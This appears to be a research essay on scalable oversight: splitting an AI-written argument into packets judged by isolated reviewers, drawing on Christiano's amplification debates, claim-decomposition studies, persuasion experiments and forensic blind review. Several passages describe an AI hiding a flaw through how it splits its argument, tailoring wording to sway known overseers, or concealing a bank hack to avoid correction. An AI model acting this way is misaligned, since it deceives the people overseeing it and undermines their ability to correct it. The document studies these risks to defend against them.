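The five-step argument shows at most that no single piece corrupts its reader. Christiano also needs the group to behave well when all its members do, but he acknowledges that this isn't guaranteed. For example, suppose a group of helpers has to decide what an AI assistant should do for its user. One helper answers the question "What does the user want?" and another works out which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions sound innocent, and both helpers may answer carefully.

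The first answer will be slightly wrong. It might describe the user as caring about saving money above all else. The second helper, who takes this description as given, may correctly conclude that the assistant should make the savings plan hard to cancel, because the user might save less if they could cancel it. The user then has an assistant that resists correction, although nobody in the group wanted that. Christiano calls the missing quality corrigibility, which roughly means being honest and helpful and leaving people able to correct what the system does.

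Christiano later suggested a better second question: what should the assistant do, given that this is only its best guess about the user's values? That wording leaves room to check with the user first. But someone has to recognise that the original wording was dangerous, and he accepts that good sense alone isn't enough for this. The people dividing up the work have to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and he was counting on further theoretical work to identify them.

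A review usually ends in a verdict rather than a plan, so this exact failure is less likely there. But something similar can happen if, to decide whether the city should switch methods, the coordinator asks one reviewer to list what the city wants from its water and a second to judge which method scores best on that list. An omission would go unnoticed, because the second reviewer has no reason to doubt the list and the first doesn't know how much depends on it.

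Christiano is also concerned about harmful ideas that spread from one member of a group to another. Separate review is less exposed to this risk because each reviewer sends a verdict only to the coordinator. A corrupted reviewer therefore can't corrupt anyone else, though it can still approve a false step.

### Skills that need the whole

Some judgments may be impossible to divide. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who discussed the scheme with Christiano at length, gave the example of translation. A person who has learned from many French sentences and their English versions may be unable to write down what they know. They can use that knowledge only by translating, which requires seeing the whole sentence. If ten people each see two words of it, none of them can use most of what they have learned.

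Christiano replied that he would divide the task anyway, so that no translator would see the whole sentence, and accept a worse translation. After enough rounds of division, the system might have no knowledge of French and would have to rely on help such as a dictionary. He calls the person in such a system an impoverished overseer, who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He cares about whether enough of these overseers together could still work out anything that careful reasoning can reach. If so, they could make up for lost skills by learning to use outside sources, including human experts, though every outside source brings back some of the risk.

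Wei Dai chose a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still, and he and Christiano tried the method on it. Christiano's procedure is to cut the sentence in two at every possible point, list the plausible meanings of each half, and then judge how plausible each combination is. This easily produced one reading, but he conceded that finding the other would require going much deeper and might require searching a very large database of how people use such phrases. A fluent reader who sees the whole sentence has a fair chance of noticing both readings.

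Christiano was more optimistic about pictures. In a game he played three times, two debaters argued over what an image showed, using smaller and smaller claims. One might say the animal is a cat because its ears are pointed, then that an ear's two edges meet at 60 degrees, and so on until they disagreed about a single pixel that the judge could look at. He thought an honest player could win quite easily. Wei Dai answered that this works only when people can explain the difference. Most people can tell two similar faces apart without being able to explain how, so a debater would have nothing to break into smaller claims.

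Wei Dai also thought the loss goes beyond special skills. People often don't notice that a phrase is ambiguous unless they see its context, so reviewers who see only fragments will tend to read them too literally. Recognizing what a request really means, or what its author would object to, also depends on knowledge that people can't put into words. Sending the question to outside experts doesn't solve the problem, because they can't apply everything they know to a small piece, and a large piece may corrupt them.

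Christiano answers in part that a system can make mistakes and still be trying to help. Wei Dai had described an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks a bank, unaware that its user would object. Christiano counts that as a failure of competence, unless the AI kept the hack secret to avoid being corrected. He hopes that competence would increase as the group grew. The distinction matters when the worry is an AI that turns against its users, but it matters little to a city, which ends up with unsafe water whether its reviewers were corrupted or too literal.

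Giving separate reviewers larger pieces can avoid some of this loss. A radiologist can receive a complete scan without the report that interprets it, and a translator can receive a complete sentence without the rest of the letter. The chief engineer's sense that something about the report is off would be harder to preserve, since it may not come from any particular sentence.

Saunders considered the same choice for Christiano's training scheme. High-bandwidth oversight uses people's common sense, and researchers could try some version of it right away. But an input that corrupts one person can spread through the system, and the chance that someone is corrupted grows with the number of people involved. Low-bandwidth oversight might prevent that, but researchers would first have to work out how to reason explicitly about things people now handle by intuition. Considering this made Saunders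 more nervous about whether the scheme would work. He also warned against mixing the arguments for the two versions by finding the scheme plausible because people can obviously do useful work in 15 minutes, then trusting it because Christiano had argued that tiny questions are safe. The same warning applies to a coordinator who sends reviewers 100-word packets but relies on the safety of ten-word ones.

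## Splitting an argument into steps that can be judged alone

How well a hundred-word packet protects its reviewer depends on what the coordinator puts in it. A careless split can also drop a condition that the conclusion needs, or tidy up a faulty argument until it looks sound.

### From the report to a set of steps

The coordinator first writes down the root claim. The water report's version, that the water will be safe all year, leaves out which water and which treatment. A version that stands alone is "The city's water, treated with the new method, will be safe to drink on every day of the year." The words "on every day" only spell out what "all year" normally means, so that a reviewer doesn't take the claim to be about a yearly average.

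Next come the premises. The report states four, about the germs the method removes at 20 °C, the germs in the city's water, the standard and the average temperature. It also relies on some that it never states. The standard sets a limit on germs, while the root claim is about safety. The trials took place in a laboratory, while the root claim is about the city. The coordinator therefore adds:

- A. Water that meets the standard is safe to drink.
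- B. At the same temperature, the method removes the same share of germs in the city's plant as in the laboratory.

B needs careful wording because an added premise should close only one gap. If B said "The method works as well in the city's plant as in the laboratory", which is a more natural sentence, a link reviewer could take it to cover January, and the coordinator would have repaired the argument by accident. A coordinator who notices the January gap at this stage can ask the author for evidence about cold water, or add the missing premise and send it for a separate claim check, but slipping it into statement 1 would hide the fault.

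Few arguments pass a strict check without added premises. In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) translated AI models' reasoning into formal logic and used a program to test whether each step followed. On questions about logic puzzles, biomedicine and tax law, between 0.6% and 3.3% of the reasoning passed without added premises, and 15.2% to 45.2% passed when the system could add premises from the source text or from common sense. A model acting as judge found 77% to 81% of the common-sense premises necessary and the rest, about one in five, unnecessary.

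*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a splitting procedure that the coordinator can draw on. Its system checks whether comments in peer reviews get the facts of a paper right. A language model rewrites each comment as one to six premises, including those the comment only implies. For example, the question "Did the authors test other models?" presupposes that the paper doesn't test them. The model's instructions are to write each premise as a single sentence that makes sense without the comment. It must also stay close to the reviewer's claim, add nothing the reviewer didn't assert or imply, and not judge whether a premise is true.

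Song and colleagues withheld the paper from the splitting model to save money, but this also prevents the model from adjusting a premise to fit the evidence. A human coordinator can get the same benefit by listing the premises before opening the laboratory results.

The coordinator then ties each step to the premises it needs. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define these as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify the new one. If F(s | P) equals 1 when a reader can verify step s from the set P, and 0 otherwise, then

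- F(s | P) = 1
- F(s | P without p) = 0, for every premise p in P

Leaving out a necessary premise is worse than including an unnecessary one, because a reviewer can't verify a sound step without all the premises it depends on. On four sets of mathematics problems, GPT-4o found 90% to 94% of the necessary premises, but 14% to 31% of those it listed were unnecessary. Extra premises still have a drawback in separate review, because they show the reviewer more of the argument.

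*Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026) adds that a link between two statements should mean that one actually uses the other. Two statements may be adjacent or cover the same subject without either supporting the other. Alternative arguments for the same conclusion should also be kept separate. If the water report also mentioned that a neighbouring city uses the method safely, that would be a second argument for the root claim. Mixing the two arguments would let the strong parts of one hide the weak parts of the other.

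Then the coordinator rewrites each step so that it makes sense alone, and removes the rhetoric. In a real report, the sentence behind statement 4 might read: "As any experienced engineer will recognise, it averages a comfortable 20 °C over the year, exactly where the method excelled." The coordinator changes "it" to "the city's water" and cuts the flattery and "comfortable". The final phrase, "exactly where the method excelled", is harder because it contains the faulty inference. The coordinator cuts it from the claim check on temperatures, where it would only show the reviewer which answer is wanted, and the link check tests the inference.

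Sentences with nothing to check can be left out. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sets aside such sentences, for example "This seems reasonable". But qualifiers like "only", "up to" and "in most trials" have to stay, because a method that removes up to 99.9% of germs may usually remove far fewer.

Splitting an argument into steps must also preserve its mistakes. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for the first error in a mathematical proof. They instruct the model that splits the proof to keep the proof's conclusions, numbers and scope exactly as they are. If that model corrected an error while splitting the proof, the checker could not find it.

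The safest practice is to write each statement once, number it, and copy it unchanged into every packet that needs it. The instructions in *VeryTrace* (2026) tell a model to cite premises by number and not to reword them. This rule would prevent "averages 20 °C" in one packet from becoming "is at 20 °C" in another.

### Two finished packets

The packet for the claim check on statement 4 could look like this, with invented readings:

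| Part | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Statement | The city's water averages 20 °C over the year. |
| Evidence | Mean temperature for each month of last year, January to December, in °C: 12, 13, 16, 19, 23, 27, 28, 27, 24, 21, 17, 13. |
| Definitions | "The city's water" is the water entering the treatment plant. The average is the mean of the twelve monthly figures. |
| Question | Does the evidence show that the statement is true? Answer yes, no or can't tell, and give your reason in one sentence. |

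The packet for the link check on the root claim contains no evidence:

| Part | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Premises | 1. The new method removes 99.9% of the listed germs at 20 °C. 2. The city's water contains only listed germs. 3. Water with 99.9% of its germs removed meets the standard. 4. The city's water averages 20 °C over the year. A. Water that meets the standard is safe to drink. B. At the same temperature, the method removes the same share of germs in the city's plant as in the laboratory. |
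| Conclusion | The city's water, treated with the new method, will be safe to drink on every day of the year. |
| Definitions | "Listed germs" are those named in the laboratory's trial plan. "The city's water" is the water entering the treatment plant. |
| Question | Assume that all the premises are true, even any you doubt. Does the conclusion follow? If not, describe a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. |

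The first reviewer can see that January averaged 12 °C but has no reason to think this matters, because the packet doesn't mention the trials at 20 °C. They add up the readings, get 240, divide by 12 and answer yes. They may also wonder whether one year of readings is enough, which is a fair objection and a reason to offer "can't tell" as an answer. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that a checker harms the final verdict much less by abstaining on part of a claim than by confidently picking the wrong label for it.

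The second reviewer has to look for a counterexample, and a cold day in January provides one. Asking for a counterexample also discourages vague objections. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) uses a similar rule for an AI agent that checks proofs. The agent can call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific fault, such as a false statement or an invalid inference. If it can't confirm a step but finds no specific fault, it leaves the step open.

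The two checks have to stay separate because a step can pass one and fail the other. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model works out how long ago the Hubble Space Telescope was launched by taking 1992 as the launch year and subtracting it from 2025. The subtraction follows from the premise, so it passes the link check, but Hubble was launched in 1990, so the premise fails the claim check.

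### How large a step should be, and how much context it needs

The coordinator could instead have made "The new method will bring the city's water up to the standard" a single step. Its reviewer would need the laboratory results, the water samples, the standard and the thermometer readings, which is most of the report. A reviewer can also wrongly accept a large step because part of it is true. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which the splitter left a statement with several parts whole, and the checking model accepted it on evidence for only some of those parts.

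At the other extreme, the coordinator could send out each monthly temperature as a separate claim. That would produce twelve correct verdicts, none of which matters much, and give reviewers more chances to make a mistake. *CREDENCE* (2026) compared its own method of splitting claims with a widely used one on five sets of fact-checking questions. Its method was more accurate on all five, by 1 to 22 percentage points, and the paper interprets this as a sign that the older method splits too finely and adds noise.

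The best step size also depends on who does the checking. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checking models don't always do best on the pieces that a standard splitting method produces. A coordinator can try a few sizes on old cases with known answers. If there are no such cases, it is reasonable to stop splitting when each step makes one assertion that one body of evidence can settle.

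Small steps need more context, but the evidence on how much to give is mixed. Sun's agent rejected three valid proofs, mainly because experts in the field leave some assumptions unstated. In one case, they assume that a certain kind of mathematical group is linear, which the general definition doesn't guarantee. The agent accepted that proof after Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

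*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes a mistake that more context might have exposed. A girl has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and the problem asks how many pennies she has after her parents give her more. The model converts the quarters into 250 pennies. The check of that step misses the mistake because "pennies" can mean coins or an amount of money.

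But context can also bring back the author's framing. If the packet defines listed germs as "the dangerous germs that the new method was designed to eliminate", it gives the reviewer a favorable view of the method. To avoid this, the coordinator can take definitions from the standard or the trial plan, which the AI didn't write, and can explain what a term means without saying why it matters to the argument.

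### Who should do the splitting

The AI that wrote an argument can propose how to split it, but someone else should decide. The AI could split it with the least work because it has already worked out how the parts fit together, but it can also choose steps that hide a flaw. For example, it might offer the step "The laboratory tested the method at the temperature of the city's water" and cite 20 °C as both the trial temperature and the water's yearly average. A reviewer checking this as a factual claim would see two matching numbers and could miss the inference from the yearly average to the water's actual temperature.

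A human coordinator has no such motive but reads everything, including the sick child and the compliment to the engineer. A coordinator who is persuaded may word the packets generously and may overlook an unstated premise because it seems too obvious to mention. The exposure would be smaller if somebody else removed the opening story first, but the coordinator would still read the facts, which persuaded people most in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

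A separate AI model could split the argument instead. It wouldn't have to judge whether the argument is right, so the argument may be less able to persuade it, though nobody seems to have tested this. Models are competent at routine splitting. *VetScore* (2026), on fact-checking answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 splits that found faults in 11, most of them minor. Five changed the meaning slightly, three left a statement only partly divided, and two contained a word such as "it" with nothing to refer to.

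Faults in the split can matter more when the model must also supply unstated premises. Song and colleagues had three people trace a sample of their system's failures. Where the system had wrongly flagged reviewers' comments on language-technology papers as suspect, the split caused 58% of the errors by adding to, redirecting or blurring what the reviewer said. On machine-learning papers, the system did better when stricter instructions limited the model to what the reviewer asserted or directly presupposed, plus at most one premise from general knowledge. The gain is uncertain because that set had only 216 comments.

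Two independent splits would show where the splitters disagree. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared ChatGPT's splits of 277 sentences with those of human annotators. The two produced different numbers of claims for 66 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more for 48 of them. When the numbers matched, the wording was very similar. Most differences in number may therefore only reflect how finely each splitter cuts, so the coordinator has to compare what the pieces assert. Agreement is weak evidence that a split is right if the same smooth sentence misled both splitters.

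As another safeguard, a reviewer can compare the finished split with the original. The reviewer can use the criteria in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, under which each piece should be checkable, clear and faithful to the original, and together the pieces should cover everything without repetition. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends deleting any piece that the original doesn't support. With one splitting method, this removed an average of only 1.2 pieces out of 43.5. Deletion can't restore anything the splitter left out. Under a strict reading, it would also remove A and B, so the coordinator has to label such additions. Sun's rule helps with omissions by requiring every sentence with mathematical content in a proof to appear word for word in the record of at least one step.

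Wang and colleagues turn the comparison into a score. Their system translates steps into a formal language, and a model rates how well each translation matches the original:

S = √(P × C) × H

P is the average match score for the premises, C is the match score for the conclusion, and H is an overall rating. All three range from 0 to 1. Suppose the coordinator's split shortens statement 4 to "the city's water is at 20 °C". A checker might score that premise 0.2 and each of the other five premises 1, which makes P about 0.87. If C and H are both 1, S is 0.93, which looks excellent even though the change has hidden the argument's only fault. Wang and colleagues' system therefore also revises a translation when any critical part scores too low. A coordinator should likewise reject a split if even one premise has been altered.

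Anyone who compares the split with the original has to read the whole report, so they shouldn't vote on it either. A sensible arrangement would have two models unconnected with the author split the report, one person settle their differences, and another compare the result with the original. No known study tests whether this works on an argument written to mislead.

### Whole chains and single steps

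The best evidence for giving a reviewer only one step and its premises comes from tests of models checking mathematical reasoning. Ling and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, worked solutions to six kinds of problem. Half of the solutions were valid and half contained a mistake. When the model judged each solution whole, it approved 97% of the valid ones but caught only 7% of the faulty ones. When it judged one step at a time and saw only the premises that step needed, it approved 85% of the valid solutions and caught 54% of the faulty ones. Average accuracy rose from 52% to 69%.

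Part of this came from the model being more willing to reject solutions, but it also became better at telling good solutions from bad ones. In signal detection theory terms, these averages imply that c rose from about −1.7 to −0.5 and d′ from about 0.4 to 1.1. The comparison is imperfect because the solutions for the step-by-step test were in a special format with numbered premises.

A second test used the same format and still checked single steps, but gave the model every earlier statement, needed or not. The model approved only 66% of the valid solutions and caught 48% of the faulty ones. Removing the unneeded statements therefore helped mostly by preventing false alarms. Without a worked example of a check in its instructions, the model caught only 31% of the faulty solutions, even when it saw only the premises each step needed. Splitting brought no improvement on one task, joining the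 last letters of a list of words, where each step depended on all the earlier ones.

Mukherjee and colleagues found similar gains with somewhat newer models. On wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, GPT-4o detected 48% of the steps that contained their own mistake when it was given all the preceding work, and 55% when it was given only the premises it had identified. The gain was larger for steps that were sound in themselves but built on an earlier mistake, with detection rising from 13% to 45%. The model didn't have to detect these itself, because a program traced each known mistake through the premise links. A coordinator with a numbered tree can trace mistakes the same way. On correct solutions to harder problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 92%.

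For stronger models, splitting alone seems to add less. Wang and colleagues tested two models on 350 competition-level problems, counting an answer as right only if it named the first faulty step or correctly found no fault:

| How the model checked the proof | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof at once | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| With a map of the steps | 75.7% | 65.7% |
| Small steps, judged in ordinary language | 73.4% | 71.1% |
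| Full system, including formal checks | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Full system with looser checks on translation | 70.9% | 70.9% |

Judging small steps in ordinary language helped the small model a lot, but GPT-5.4 gained only about one percentage point, or four proofs. When the system was less strict about matching its translations to the original, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than when it read the whole proof. An unfaithful split can evidently cancel out all the gains from the other checks. None of these versions kept the reviewers fully apart, because their local findings were assessed together in a final stage.

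Sun's test used 21 research-level proofs, 11 valid and 10 invalid, and ran each method three times. GPT-5.4 reading whole proofs accepted an average of 2.33 invalid proofs and rejected 2.67 valid ones. A related model working sentence by sentence accepted one invalid proof and rejected two valid ones. Sun's agent, which also recorded the premises of every step, accepted no invalid proofs and rejected three valid ones. The last two methods each gave 18 correct verdicts, so tracking premises changed the kind of mistakes but not the number. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun just told it to find any flaws or significant gaps. Sun suspects that its training data included the proofs or discussions of them, but the result still suggests that a good prompt to one strong model can work as well as an elaborate procedure.

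### Does splitting help fact-checking?

Fact-checkers have also tried splitting ordinary claims into parts, with mixed results. In *MiniCheck* (2024), dividing claims into two to four facts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised checking models, while multiplying the cost by two to four. *QuanTemp* (2024), which covers claims about numbers, reports that splitting raised its main accuracy score by 31.6%, but also describes errors from splitting too much or too little.

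Akhter and colleagues explain some of the disagreement by the evidence supplied with each claim. They divided 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the passages in news articles that bore on each one. Splitting clearly helped when each smaller claim came with its own passages, but it didn't help and often did harm when the researchers repeated all the evidence after every claim. The improvement also depended on reliable verdicts on the smaller claims, and the model received all of a rumour's claims together when it judged the rumour. Still, the result supports giving the reviewer of statement 4 only the thermometer readings.

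Song and colleagues' system comes closer to separate review, because each check covers one premise and the checking model sees the whole paper but not the other premises or the original comment. They measured how often a system rates a comment with an error as more suspect than a correct one, where guessing would score 50%. On language-technology papers, GPT-5.5 scored 63.2% when judging whole comments. Jev, a much cheaper model, scored 49.9% on whole comments and 63.0% on premises that GPT-5.5 had written. Splitting comments into premises thus let Jev roughly match GPT-5.5 at about half the cost, but using GPT-5.5 to check the premises was no more accurate than using Jev. The system was also worse than GPT-5.5 at spotting errors of judgment, such as an unreasonable request, which often don't depend on any one false premise.

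All these experiments measure accuracy on claims or proofs that were not written to manipulate the checker, so they can't show how much persuasion a split removes. They also don't guarantee to the coordinator that the split is right. In *SoK*, a September survey of 121 works on formal methods and fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) found no criterion under which dividing a claim into smaller ones preserves its truth. True premises and valid links do guarantee a true conclusion, but only for the tree the coordinator wrote, which may differ from the report.

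Kekatos and colleagues also point out that a sentence can make sense alone and still be too vague to check. Replacing "it" with "the city's water" doesn't specify which year the average covers or where the temperature was measured. Even a split that keeps every statement true can lose what the original implied. A reader of the report would take "averages 20 °C" to suggest that the water stays close to 20 °C. The reviewer of statement 4 checks only the arithmetic, so nobody checks this suggestion unless someone writes it down as a premise or the link reviewer notices that the argument depends on it.

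## Assigning the steps and keeping the reviewers apart

The compliment in the water report works because the AI knows that the chief engineer will read it. If the coordinator finalizes the packets before assigning them to reviewers at random, the AI can't know whether statement 4 will go to a retired chemist or a young accountant, so it can't tailor the wording to either. It also can't steer its weakest step towards the most lenient reviewer.

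The AI may still know who is in the pool. If every reviewer is an engineer employed by the city, an argument tailored to engineers will suit most of them. A more varied pool is harder to tailor an argument to, but some steps need particular knowledge. The evidence for statement 1 needs a reviewer who can interpret a laboratory trial, and if the city has only two microbiologists, choosing between them at random does little to hide who the reviewer will be.

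### How much does tailoring add?

Random assignment can remove only the persuasion that tailoring adds, and the evidence on how much it adds is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring in their political experiments. They put the participant's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included these details and nine facts such as age and party, or had a second model use all this information to pick the most persuasive reply. Tailoring added an average of 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point, much less than instructing the model to supply facts did.

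A smaller experiment seemed to show a much larger effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held short online debates, each against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with these data than against a human without them. Against GPT-4 without the data, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the data than without.

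Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase in odds at 48.7%, with P = 0.07 and a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The original article reported a significant difference, with P = 0.04, because of a calculation error. Tailoring may therefore have done nothing, or it may have more than doubled the odds. The same experiment supplied the only personalised comparison among the 12 in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, so their average provides almost no evidence about tailoring.

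Results from 2026 are mixed on whether tailoring an appeal to its reader raises more money. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people short appeals from cancer charities and let them share out a 10-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 and human writers had tailored some appeals to readers of a particular age group, sex, political leaning and religiosity, and had kept others generic. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored appeals raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642, tailored appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic ones 11.1%. The AI's appeals were the same in both experiments, so the difference must come from the new readers, the new human writers or chance.

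Participants in the second experiment found AI appeals tailored to somebody unlike them less persuasive than the AI's generic appeals, rating them an average of 4.55 out of 7 compared with 4.94. If reviewers are drawn at random, an AI that tailors its argument to the reviewers it expects may therefore do worse than one that writes for everybody.

A packet is a single short text, which may be too little for tailoring to work. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) reports no detectable link between fitting an individual message to the reader's personality and the reader's immediate rating of it. Live conversation gives an author more opportunity to tailor. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. When the chatbot secretly received these measurements, participants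 rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale. The chatbot was also given extra instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, which may explain part of the gain.

On this evidence, random assignment alone gives little protection. The average gain of 0.43 points is about a twentieth of what Hackenburg and colleagues' models achieved with a basic instruction to persuade, and generic persuasion works on randomly drawn reviewers too. But the models in these studies had only a few facts about each stranger. An AI that has written for the same chief engineer for a year, and knows which of its reports she approved, might achieve a much larger gain. A random draw takes almost no effort, so the coordinator may as well use one.

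### Drawing the reviewers

The coordinator can work in this order:

1. Fix the wording of every packet and store a copy.
2. Draw reviewers at random from the people qualified to judge each step.
3. Limit how many steps of the same argument one person may see.
4. Forbid reviewers to discuss the packets until everyone has recorded a verdict.
5. After each verdict, ask whether the reviewer recognised the argument.
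6. Discard contaminated verdicts and draw replacements.

The draw works only if the author can't revise any packet after learning the names. The coordinator must wait until after the verdict to ask the recognition question, because asking earlier would invite the reviewer to start guessing. A useful version is "Have you read or heard about the report, and what do you think it concludes?" A reviewer of statement 4 who answers "something about water temperature" knows nothing beyond the packet, but one who answers "that the new treatment is safe all year" knows which verdict would support the report, and the coordinator should discard that reviewer's verdict. Link reviewers always know the conclusion they are judging, so the coordinator should ask them only whether they have read or heard about the report.

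Contamination is a practical problem, which Ought also ran into in its experiment. The coordinator should write down the rule for discarding verdicts before seeing any of them. Otherwise, they will be tempted to find contamination mainly in the verdicts they dislike.

Keeping reviewers apart takes a lot of people. Suppose an argument has S steps, each step needs r reviewers and nobody may see more than m steps. The reviewers then have to produce S × r verdicts between them, and each supplies at most m, so

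number of people ≥ S × r / m

An argument with 20 steps and 3 reviewers per step needs at least 60 people if each sees one step, and 30 if each sees two. If the coordinator expects to discard one verdict in ten, the 60 rises to 67.

The water report needs six claim checks, one for each of the four statements and the added premises A and B, and one link check on the root claim. With three reviewers per check, that takes 21 people if each sees one packet, or 12 if the claim reviewers see two each. The three link reviewers shouldn't also do claim checks, because they see all six premises and the conclusion, so the other nine people do the 18 claim reviews.

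A higher cap reduces the number of reviewers needed, but one careless reviewer then affects two steps. Someone who receives both statement 1 and statement 4 will also see "20 °C" twice and may guess where the argument is going. They might notice the January fault, but neither packet includes a question that would let them report it. Revisions also use up reviewers. If the argument fails its link check and the AI adds a statement about cold water, the new claim check and the repeated link check need six fresh reviewers.

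### Blind examination in forensic science

Some forensic laboratories appoint a case manager, whose job is close to the coordinator's. The case manager knows the whole case and passes on only what the examiner's task requires. An examiner who compares two fingerprints needs only the prints, but might otherwise also hear that the suspect has confessed.

There is good evidence that irrelevant context affects examiners. In an early experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments of the same prints when they believed the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko that found effects of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

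*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes how a Dutch fingerprint unit limits this. Only one examiner knows the context of a case. That examiner assesses the quality of the mark and decides how thoroughly to search for a match. After that, the computer system shows little more than a case number. Examiners also don't handle marks from crimes in their own region. A city could similarly recruit reviewers from elsewhere, who are less likely to have heard about its plans for the water.

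Some information is necessary for a task and can still bias it. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print, but one who studies it first may then find its features in a blurred mark from the crime scene. Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which examiners receive information, so that they analyse the mark before they see the suspect's print. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI moved towards this approach partly because it had wrongly matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official inquiry had criticised the circular reasoning behind the match. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version for other kinds of expert, who start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A forensic pathologist, for instance, examines the body first.

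The same method would suit the packet for statement 4. The reviewer could average the twelve readings and record the result before seeing the report's figure of 20 °C. A link reviewer could read the premises, write down what they establish about the water's safety, and then compare this with the root claim. That might help expose the January fault, because a reviewer who hasn't yet seen the words "on every day of the year" has less reason to read them into the premises.

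Evidence for keeping reviewers' verdicts apart comes from firearms examination. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* reports a European study of casework in which a second examiner checked the first one's conclusion. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know what the first had concluded. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status. This is a single study, and more disagreement doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy, since the blind examiner may be wrong. But it suggests that when a reviewer already knows a colleague's answer, their agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

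*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes Bill Thompson's reply to the objection that context makes forensic decisions more accurate. He modelled what happens when irrelevant information leads an examiner to require less similarity before declaring a match. In his model, this can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. Explanations similarly lowered the pass mark that AI judges applied.

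Thompson's result concerns information irrelevant to the examiner's task. In an argument, relevance depends on the check. The laboratory's 20 °C is irrelevant to a reviewer who averages the thermometer readings, but a reviewer who judges whether the conclusion follows needs it. The forensic evidence is therefore much stronger support for isolating reviewers who check claims than for isolating those who check links. It also comes from tests of separate parts of the practice, such as the effect of context and of blind verification, rather than tests of a case manager's whole procedure.

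### Fresh sessions of an AI model

AI reviewers would solve the staffing problem. A coordinator can open 60 sessions of one model, give each one packet, and then close them. As long as the coordinator switches off any memory feature, no session has access to another's packet.

In every session, the model still has what it learned in training. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model 300 claims, supplying only evidence about other claims. The model should usually have declined to give a verdict, but it gave one on 43 claims, and 27 of those verdicts matched the fact-checkers'. A model trained on text containing the water report's argument could likewise recognise it from one packet.

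Random assignment doesn't help when every session runs the same model, because the author knows which model will review each step. If the author has access to that model, it can try hundreds of wordings and keep the one that wins approval. That wording will probably work on the other copies too, as Christiano feared with ten copies of himself.

Copies also tend to make the same honest mistakes. Researchers measure this with the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 if reviewers' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur on the same questions. A panel of n reviewers then carries about as much information as

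n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. This is a measure of information, and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the correlation in 2.51 million estimates of quantities by 15 open models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine models with human annotators at judging what short texts imply, a task that resembles a link check.

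| Panel | Error correlation | Independent reviewers it is worth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 answers from one open model | 0.91 | 1.1 | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.2 to 2.5 | Kohli |
| Ten human annotators | not given | 4.0 to 5.8 | Kohli |

The human figure is rough because Kohli estimated it from pooled answers and treated the annotators as interchangeable, but forecasting shows a similar gap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average error correlation between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini at 0.77, and the typical figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

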